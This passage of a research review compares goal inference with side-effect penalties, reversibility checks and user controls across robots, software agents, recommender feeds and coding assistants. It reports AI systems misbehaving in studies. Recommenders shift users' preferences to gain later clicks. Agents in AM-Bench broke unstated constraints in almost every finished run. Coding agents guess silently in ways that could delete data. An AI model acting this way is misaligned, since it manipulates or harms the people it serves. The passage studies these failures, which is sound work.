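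In the last row, the penalty did better than inference. The robot knew where the person had started, and no sensible route from there led past the vase. The unbroken vase was therefore no evidence that anyone cared about it, and the robot using inference walked through it. The penalty saved the vase because it didn't depend on such evidence. But when Shah and colleagues didn't tell the robot where the person had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and learned to avoid it. With that change, inference did at least as well as the penalty on every task.

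The researchers designed these small tasks to illustrate the method, so the number of wins on each side means little. The conditions also favoured inference, because the inferring robot had a list of relevant features, including the number of broken vases, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them. Relative reachability needed no such list. If the list had left out broken vases, the inferring robot could not have learned to protect them, but the relative reachability penalty would still have worked as long as the state recorded whether the vase was broken.

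The study did test one kind of misspecification. When the robot assumed that the person had been in the room for much longer than they had, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at picking apples, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggested that the person didn't want them very much. In general, the robot did no worse with a wrong assumption about time than it would have by following its stated reward alone.

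Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere with other people's changes because it relies on the starting state. The toy train is evidence against that in one simple case. A penalty on any difference from the starting state made the robot break the train at once to keep it in place, while the inferring robot correctly gave no weight to the train's position. Neither paper tried the method on the sushi belt. The method has another weakness that seems harder to fix. People value the oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the robot can't infer from its presence that they want it, though a penalty could still protect it.

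### Learning which actions have no way back

Relative reachability needs a map of which states lead to which, and a robot in a new place usually doesn't have one. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) replaces the map with a program that learns to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. A recording may show a robot at the window and then the door, or in the opposite order, but it will never show a broken vase before the same vase intact. If two events always occur in the same order, the program treats the change between them as probably irreversible.

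Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* gives the practical motive that robots are expensive and should avoid actions that might break their parts. The exercise needs no reward or human labels, but it does depend on varied behaviour. If a robot always recharges after a delivery, the order is just as regular as with the vase, even though the robot could recharge first.

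*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method because it uses one threshold for every situation and judges reversibility within a fixed window of time, so it misses ways back that take longer. Its alternative keeps a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps and adds a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier state.

### Undo for software agents

Changes in software are easier to undo than physical damage such as a broken vase, and language-model agents have made rollback a practical concern. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some actions can be undone. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that can abandon a failing approach and return to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. *NaSh* (2025)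 proposes that online services offer an undo routine for each action and state its conditions, such as a deadline or a nonrefundable payment.

Undoing an agent's action can also run into the baseline problem. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a case in which an agent edits a file, a colleague then edits another paragraph, and the system restores the copy it saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Like the robot that took away the sushi, the system had treated the starting state as the right one. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit. If both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out.

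They also sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools with some effect, they rated 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched. Part of the difficulty is that an action's name doesn't settle whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a message, for example, doesn't make people who have read it forget it. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor.

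Asking permission before every action that is hard to undo would also interrupt people often. When Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of an agent, only 119 of the 770 harmless, successful runs would have finished without a request for approval. They compared their rule with other permission rules, not with an agent that inferred what the user wanted.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Its gate looks up each proposed action in a handwritten list of ways to undo it, and blocks the action unless the list contains a good enough one. The main alternative tested was adapted from an earlier system called InferAct, and used a language model to judge whether the action fitted the user's intent. Six agents handled simulated customer requests, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of agent, type of business and safeguard. The table shows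 the average task reward across the six agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of business | No safeguard | Intent critic | Reversibility gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The gate beat the intent critic with all six agents on airline tasks and lost with five of the six on both retail and telecom tasks, though many of the differences were small. It may have lost on retail tasks because the actions it blocked most often there included returning and exchanging delivered goods, which are hard to undo but are also what customers ask for.

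The airline result is weaker evidence for reversibility than it looks. In a separate test with one small agent, Kang and colleagues limited the list to exact inverses. The airline list had none, so the gate blocked nearly every change to a booking. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. Blocking nearly every change therefore helped about as much as checking for an undo, perhaps because weak agents often make the wrong change. The two agents that did best on airline tasks without a safeguard did worse with the gate, and none of the six agents is close to the best models of late 2026. Task reward also doesn't count harm, so these scores could understate the value of a gate that prevented a few disasters.

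## Do recommender users do better with controls than with preference prediction?

A bad suggestion in a social media feed usually does less damage than a wrongly changed flight booking, because the person can scroll past it. A feed can also show only a few of the thousands of posts available. Both facts favour prediction under the break-even rule for acting on a guess. Suppose a person would value 100 of today's 10,000 new posts and will look at 20. Twenty random posts would include 0.2 valuable ones on average, while 20 chosen by a predictor that is right one time in ten would include two.

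Recommender systems, the programs that choose and order posts, videos or products, rely heavily on prediction, mostly of what people will click, like or watch. People may choose differently on reflection. A feed can also show the newest posts first, without a preference model, or give people controls and follow their instructions.

### Why a longer session can be a worse one

A feed that ranks posts by engagement gives each one a score of roughly

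score = Σ wₖ · P(k)

where P(k) is the predicted probability that the person will respond in a particular way, and wₖ is the weight of that response. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of response, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

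Suppose a feed's scoring formula counts a reply 20 times as much as a like. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. An infuriating post with a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82, so the feed shows it first. The formula treats an angry reply as a sign that the person wants more such posts.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this mistake to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. Their model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and counts only system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. A session works like this:

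- While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q.
- Each item hooks system 1 with probability p, and the person then moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".

Once system 2 has had enough, the person can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. The average session therefore has

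1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its value to the person is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |

Both changes nearly double the length of a session, so a platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between them. If p rises above about 0.91, the average value of a visit is negative and the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the person with no benefit.

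Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + p in the same example, the person gets the most value, 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last 12 items. Sessions are longest, at 30 items, when p is about 0.95, but the person then gets a value of zero.

The platform in this model fails because it wrongly treats every action as a considered choice, even though it aims only to make people happy. A well-meaning browser extension that reordered posts according to the person's past activity would make the same mistake. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how much real content is like the last row of the table. But because time spent can't show which feed serves people better, experiments need to measure satisfaction separately.

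### Newest first

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. The person chooses the accounts, and the feed doesn't estimate which posts they would like. This order favors accounts that post often, so one that posts 50 times a day gets 350 times as many places in the feed as one that posts once a week.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown to each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then went through all of these tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

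The political tweets in the engagement-based selection expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. After reading the engagement-based selection as a whole, people felt worse about their political opponents and reported more of all four emotions surveyed, including happiness. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with this feed. The extra time therefore came with only a tiny gain in overall satisfaction and lower satisfaction with political tweets. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment.

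Guess and colleagues tested longer exposure to chronological feeds, which have no preference model, by moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to them during the 2020 US election. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a George Washington University institute, reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The Star's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023) reports that their political attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not change.

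That experiment could only show the effect of leaving an algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching both to and from one on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in standard deviations.

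| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Political views didn't change in the group where some people switched the algorithm off. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because that group was about three times as large as the one where some people switched it on. Gauthier and colleagues think the difference is partly due to whom people follow. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed. Among people who started with the chronological feed,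 those who tried the algorithm would then have seen 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those who didn't, even in a chronological feed.

So an algorithm can keep influencing what a person sees after they switch to a chronological feed. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed in ways the survey didn't capture, such as wanting more control.

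Even the effect on engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed in which people could see posts only from accounts they had retweeted the month before. Retweets fell by 1.5 per person on average but rose in about a third of the months.

### Feeds that serve a goal the user didn't choose

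A platform can also keep its ranking but adjust it to serve a goal its users never asked for, such as less hostility between political parties. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers made them more or less prominent. This changed how people felt about the opposing party by two points on a 100-point scale.

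Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with 9,386 people over six months around the same election. A browser extension changed participants' desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five groups each got a different new ranking, while a control group kept the platforms' own. One new ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from reliable sources.

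Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12. Time on X rose by 19 seconds, so its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party's supporters or support for partisan violence.

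People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this effect came from two rankings, the one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Both added content from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts those people valued.

The polarisation result is modest evidence by itself. The study had ten main outcomes, and even if the feeds had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one result below the 5% threshold about 40% of the time. The similar shift in the ten-day experiment makes the result more credible. But neither experiment shows that the new feeds served their users better. Some people may want a partisan feed, and much of the benefit of reducing hostility could go to people other than the user.

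### A button that exists and a button that works

In 2015, Harper and colleagues gave users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, controls for how popular and how recent their recommended films should be. People who had these controls rated their recommendations much more positively. Their preferred settings differed, so no single default would have suited everyone. The site was still predicting which films people would like, so the study tested adding control to preference prediction rather than replacing it.

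Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues studied another MovieLens feature that let people choose which algorithm made their recommendations. A quarter of users tried it, and most of them switched only a few times and then kept one algorithm. A lasting setting may not need more use than this, so low use doesn't prove that a control has failed.

Feedback buttons take more effort from users, who have to keep reacting to individual items. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, report a Mozilla Foundation test of YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to six groups, according to its *Quantitative study*. In five of them, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal in each of four groups and nothing in the fifth, a placebo group. The sixth group didn't get the button.

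Research assistants then judged whether videos YouTube later recommended were similar to the ones people had rejected. The table combines Mozilla's figures for how many of these bad recommendations each signal prevented with the underlying rates reported by Tubefilter (2022).

| Signal sent to YouTube | Share of recommendations that were bad | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | – |
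| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The assistants mostly judged pairs of videos that a computer model selected, including many that were likely to be similar, so the 39% doesn't measure how often ordinary users see unwanted videos. The comparison with the placebo is still useful because both groups had rejected videos and differed only in what the button sent.

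The most effective signal, "Don't recommend channel", is also the closest to an order. It specifies a channel that YouTube can remove, while "Not interested" only adds evidence to a preference model that also has everything the person has watched. According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The buttons may therefore have worked as YouTube intended but not as users expected. In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of respondents thought the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*.

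Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for the same "Not interested" button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their simulated users watched videos on a topic until YouTube recommended more of them. Repeatedly clicking the button on those recommendations then removed an average of 88% of them from the homepage.

Both findings can be right. A program that only clicks the button repeatedly gives YouTube a clear signal. A real person may reject one video and then watch another like it, and Mozilla accepts that such behaviour could justify similar recommendations. The studies also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to one that a person had rejected, while Liu and colleagues counted homepage recommendations on a whole topic.

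Many YouTube users have never used the "Not interested" button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult users in the US, and 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of everyone surveyed. Making the button more effective would help only the people who use it. If unwanted videos are equally common for everyone, preventing 11% of them for those people would prevent about 5% overall, and preventing 88% would prevent about 41%.

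Only 6,147 (27%) of Mozilla's volunteers rejected any video, even though they had installed an extension to study these controls. About a sixth of the volunteers didn't have the new button, though. The design of the controls may be part of the reason. Mozilla notes that YouTube's own menus require at least two clicks to send negative feedback, and that some pages YouTube directed people to, such as its settings page, didn't do anything.

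Defaults also have a strong influence. X offered everyone a chronological feed in 2023, but only 24% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using it at the start. The other 76% had the default algorithmic feed. These figures don't show which feed people would have picked if they had to choose.

### Describing a feed in words

Users can reject a video with a button, but they can't use it to explain why. Newer tools such as *Bonsai* (2025) let people describe the feed they want in ordinary language. For example, someone could ask for local news without crime stories, which would otherwise take many clicks to communicate.

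People often leave gaps in such descriptions, such as whether "no crime stories" excludes a report on a new police chief. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interview that helps people find these gaps before a language model builds the feed. In an online study on the social network Bluesky, participants significantly preferred feeds based on these interviews to feeds based on their own written descriptions. Both kinds of feed relied on stated preferences, so the study does not show that people would prefer either to a predicted feed.

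Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, studied how people combine different kinds of control. After a first study with seven people, ten others compared three versions of a tool for building Bluesky feeds, each with more controls than the last. Participants used broad controls to set a direction, buttons on posts to refine the results, and filters to remove content. Having more controls didn't necessarily feel like more effort. Being able to check what a control had done and fix the result mattered more than the number of controls.

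These are small studies of people who had agreed to build a feed, so they don't show how many users would bother. They do suggest judging a control by whether someone who asks for fewer crime stories can then see which posts the feed removed and restore any removed by mistake.

A feed based on a person's description of what they want still involves inference, because a program has to decide which posts fit. The program uses the person's words as evidence instead of their clicks, which gives the person more control only if the program follows the words when the two conflict.

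### Which items could a user reach?

Researchers can also examine control without observing who uses it. In *Recommendations and User Agency* (2019), Dean, Rich and Recht propose an audit for recommenders that predict preferences. It uses the idea of reachability to measure how many items a user could bring into their recommendations by changing their own ratings.

Many such systems describe each film and each user with a list of numbers. They predict a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose there are four films, and the numbers stand for action and romance:

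- an action film at (1, 0);
- a romance at (0, 1);
- a documentary at (0, 0);
- a film that mixes a little of both, at (0.4, 0.4).

For a user with tastes (a, b), the predicted scores are a, b, 0 and 0.4a + 0.4b. The last score, for the mixed film, is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so it can never exceed all three. If the system recommends only one film, no set of ratings can put the mixed film clearly in first place. With two recommendations, the mixed film becomes reachable, because a user at (1, 0) gets the action film first and the mixed film second.

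A user's past ratings also affect which films they can move to first place. If someone has rated only the action film, changing that rating changes a but leaves b at zero, so the romance can at best tie with the documentary for first place. For the romance to rank first alone, the person needs a chance to rate something romantic. The audit can therefore show when a system gives people too few ways to change their recommendations.

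In later work, Curmei, Dean and Recht replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability, which suits systems that choose recommendations partly at random. They calculated how high a user could raise their chance of seeing a particular item by changing their ratings in permitted ways.

Reachability doesn't measure how hard an item is to reach, or whether the person would know how to reach it. They may also have to give ratings they don't mean. For example, someone who loves action and romance equally, at (1, 1), gets scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.8, so the mixed film comes third. They could get it into a list of two by pretending to be indifferent to romance, but the romance would then drop off the list.

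The measure also doesn't account for which items are worth reaching. A feed that picked items at random would give every item some chance of appearing, but it would rarely show the person anything they wanted, and their ratings would have no effect on it. Reachability is best used to find items that a user has no way to reach. It can't show by itself that one recommender is better than another.

### When the feed changes the preference

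So far, the recommender has had to discover fixed preferences, but it can also change them. Suppose a viewer clicks on half of the cooking videos and half of the political videos they see, in no predictable pattern. The best prediction is right half the time. The recommender then shows them mostly political videos for a month, after which they click on 90% of the political videos and 10% of the cooking ones. Predictions are now right 90% of the time, but this doesn't show that the viewer is better off.

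A recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to cause such changes if they lead to more clicks later. Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They scored the same recommendations by three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had after random recommendations. They also tested a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows the scores for recommenders trained with a perfect model of how users would change.

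| Preferences used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the recommendation | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty scored higher when judged by users' current preferences, which it had helped to create. Its recommendations scored slightly below zero by the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty lowered the score by current preferences by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. The pattern was similar when the recommenders had to train with an estimated model of how users change.

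Evaluating a recommender with estimated preferences can also understate the problem. In the simulation, the same recommender without a penalty scored 1.28 by estimates of users' original preferences, but −0.08 by their true original preferences.

Choosing a baseline for the penalty is hard, as it is for the penalties on irreversible changes. Someone who comes to love jazz because of a recommender may be glad of the change, but those recommendations would still score poorly by their original preferences. Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either, because they also expose people to things they wouldn't have looked for. A designer has to judge what is good for the person to decide which changes count as learning and which as manipulation.

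Something similar may happen with real people. In the experiment on X, those who tried the algorithm followed different accounts and expressed different political views afterwards. But the experiment can't show whether the algorithm changed what they wanted or helped them find accounts they would have liked all along.

### Predicting what people say they want

Arguments against engagement ranking don't necessarily apply to every kind of preference prediction. A platform could ask people which posts they want to see, learn to predict their answers, and rank posts by those predictions. Such a feed might satisfy people more than an engagement-based or chronological one.

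Milli and colleagues simulated a version of this. Each user had rated about 20 tweets, ten from each feed, and the simulated feed kept the ten that user most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed, and they left people happier.

But it achieved this largely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Its effect on how people felt about the two sides didn't differ significantly from the engagement-based feed's. When several tweets had the same rating, favouring those without hostility greatly reduced the hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

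This simulation used people's actual answers instead of predicting them, so choosing the highest-rated tweets was bound to raise the average rating. It shows what a feed might gain from a perfect model of stated preferences when it has only 20 tweets to choose from. A real platform would choose from far more posts and have answers for very few of them, so it would have to predict the rest with a model that could make the same kinds of error as any other learned reward model.

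Researchers are trying to make better use of the few answers users give. Milli and colleagues describe one method that uses passive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it agrees with people's stated preferences. Another method predicts when people will come back to a platform, on the theory that a return visit reflects a more considered choice than another click.

That fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which system 2 decides whether to visit. But return visits are a crude measure of how much a session was worth. In the example with v = 2 and W = 1, the person would come back for a session worth 1 as readily as for one worth 19, because both are better than staying away. A platform could distinguish the two by occasionally asking people afterward whether the time was well spent.

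## Does language make goals easy enough to infer?

Much of the case for ignoring goals comes from situations where the person can't speak. The person trapped by blocks could only wait, and the robot with four doors had to guess from footsteps which door the person wanted. But people can now tell an assistant what they want, and a language model will usually understand them. If the person says "open C, please", the robot has no reason to open B as well.

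This objection is strong when one word can name the whole goal. Larger tasks take many more words to describe, and people leave a lot of them out.

### What a request leaves out

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when part of a request is unclear. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, where the complete request was to count the lines in a file, one version asked for a suitable summary and another named the file without saying what to produce. Five language models attempted every version with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total.

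| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

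Some of these failures were unavoidable. Nobody can reliably carry out a request that has no goal, and when an agent sensibly stopped to ask a question, it got no answer and its task stayed unfinished.

The last row is more worrying because the agents seemed to be doing well. They finished as many tasks as with complete requests, but every finished run broke a rule that nobody had mentioned. As with the vase on the robot's route, the harm came from what the instructions left out. The tasks included tools that could reach protected information, so we can't infer from the 4.7% figure how often agents respect unstated rules in ordinary use.

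Real users also leave information out of their questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They found 203 cases where someone reworded a question after seeing the answer, and in 176 of them the final version added information. The most common additions were limits on scope, such as a time period or place, followed by technical terms and preferences about the answer. The proportion is probably lower for questions in general, since these were all ones that someone had chosen to reword.

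Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. Leaving out the scope or the technical terms usually made the agents' reports significantly less useful for the original question, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A user could therefore get a well-sourced report on the wrong question. The agents mostly didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

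Coding agents also make silent guesses. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Someone who wanted those values filled in could lose most of a dataset.

### Completing only what is predictable

An assistant could respond to such gaps by doing less. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* presents a method called Empower, which trains a coding assistant to write the obvious next piece of a program and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. Training works like this:

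1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is what the programmer has written so far.
2. Ask a language model how likely each next piece of the real program was, given only the text before it. The model doesn't see the problem that the program is meant to solve.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one piece at a time, until the total falls below a cutoff.
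4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

The cutoff is 2 to the power −η, where η is a number the designer chooses. Suppose the model gives the next few words a combined probability of 95%, and the programmer then has two equally likely ways to continue. With η at 0.32, the cutoff is about 80%, so the training example ends before that choice. With η at 4, the cutoff is about 6%, so the example can include three such choices.

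Predictable text carries little effective empowerment, so if the assistant writes it, the person's own next contribution should matter more. But unpredictable text isn't always important. The assistant may stop to let a programmer choose whether to call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", even though the name barely affects the program.

### Does prediction ignore the goal?

Empower has no list of goals or reward model, and it isn't told during training what a program is for. But the text before the cut often reveals the goal. After a function named "find_shortest_path", a language model will give a high probability to code that searches for a path. The assistant is even instructed to "infer what the human wants" to write next.

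The method is therefore less independent of goals than the robot that opened doors B and C. It resembles an assistant that guesses a person's goal only when it is confident, except that it guesses the next few words instead. Both depend on estimating that confidence well. If nine programmers in ten delete incomplete rows at a certain point, an assistant with a cutoff of 80% can also write the deletion for the tenth, who would have kept them.

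Predicting what people write also differs from working out what they want, because people make predictable mistakes. The assistant was trained on attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems, and the researchers kept the incorrect ones, so it could learn to complete a common bug. A language model wrote all of these solutions in place of a human programmer, so the assistant also learned that model's coding patterns.

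### How programmers responded

Eighteen people tried the method in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two programming problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants were Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One had Empower training with η set to 4, and the other had no Empower training and was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

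| Measure | Empower | Length-limited model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion, but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.240). The preference result corresponds to 14 of 18 people, and its p-value comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which also allows for a preference the other way, gives about 0.03.

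People rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants. They accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, roughly 17 per person compared with 21, because it made far fewer. Its suggestions were also about half as long. Participants may have liked being interrupted less, whether or not Empower stopped in the right places. The reported measures don't include how many people solved their problem or how quickly.

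The paper also tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with language models playing the programmer. It compared Empower with the original models, with and without a length limit, and with models trained to copy the next 10, 20 or a random number of tokens. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
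| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower came first in all six cases, though its lead in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. The original abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192%, but that figure fits only the first row's comparison with a weaker alternative that scored 9.7%. The 2026 conference abstract omits the figure.

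These simulations set η to 0.32, which is far more cautious than the setting people tried. They also show why acceptance rate is a poor measure of help. In the first row's setting, the simulated programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from a model limited to 10 tokens and 32% of Empower's, but solved nearly twice as many problems with Empower. The results don't include a programmer working alone, so they can't show how much any of these assistants helped.

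The study is good evidence that stopping where the code becomes hard to predict works better than stopping after a fixed length. But none of the alternatives it tested inferred a reward or asked the programmer a question, so it doesn't show whether Empower would beat an assistant that tried to work out what the program was for.

### Keeping a list of goals in words

Language can also make inference more flexible, because an assistant can write possible goals as sentences and revise them as the conversation continues. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must be dairy-free. The paper's version of the assistance game lets the set of possible goals grow and change.

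Their system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals after each exchange and drop those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs. The likelier set in each pair gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. A tie counts as a win for both sets or a loss for both. The system ranks the sets by their share of wins and acts on those whose share is high and fairly certain. It can ask about the others.

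A test of the ranking step shows that such a system is likely to fail at generating candidate goals. Ma and colleagues used 30 multiple-choice questions and treated the correct answer as the goal. When the 20 candidates included the correct answer in four different wordings, pairwise comparison chose it every time, while simpler prompting methods did so 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to produce the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Asking a model the question directly did about as well, at 36.7%.

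So better ranking doesn't help much if the right goal isn't on the list, though some of these failures may only show that the model didn't know the answer. A person's goal is also easier to ask about than a fact.

Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each area, at least one version matched or beat agents that used the full conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. The users were simulated and language models scored the results, but in a small check, human raters ranked the methods similarly. The comparison agents had no explicit list of goals but still tried to give users what they had asked for, so this test also compared forms of inference.

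### Watching instead of asking

A language model's general knowledge can help even when the person says nothing. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small models to infer a person's goal from their actions, without any examples labelled with the true goal. The model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability, q. Its training reward is

Σ q · [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q · log q

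where the sums run over the listed goals. The first part rewards goals that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. The second rewards the model for spreading its probabilities out. For any given list, the reward is highest when the probabilities match those from Bayes' rule, so the model learns to make a quick estimate of a calculation that would otherwise be slow.

In a simulated home, a helper trained with MindZero watched someone work and fetched things it expected them to need. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it made the person 19.1% faster. The speedup was 2.3% with the same model without this training, and 17.7% with Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model.

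The gain depended on keeping several guesses open. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the trained model could give only its single best guess, and to 5.2% without the reward for spreading its probabilities. In a separate grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup, because they changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up.

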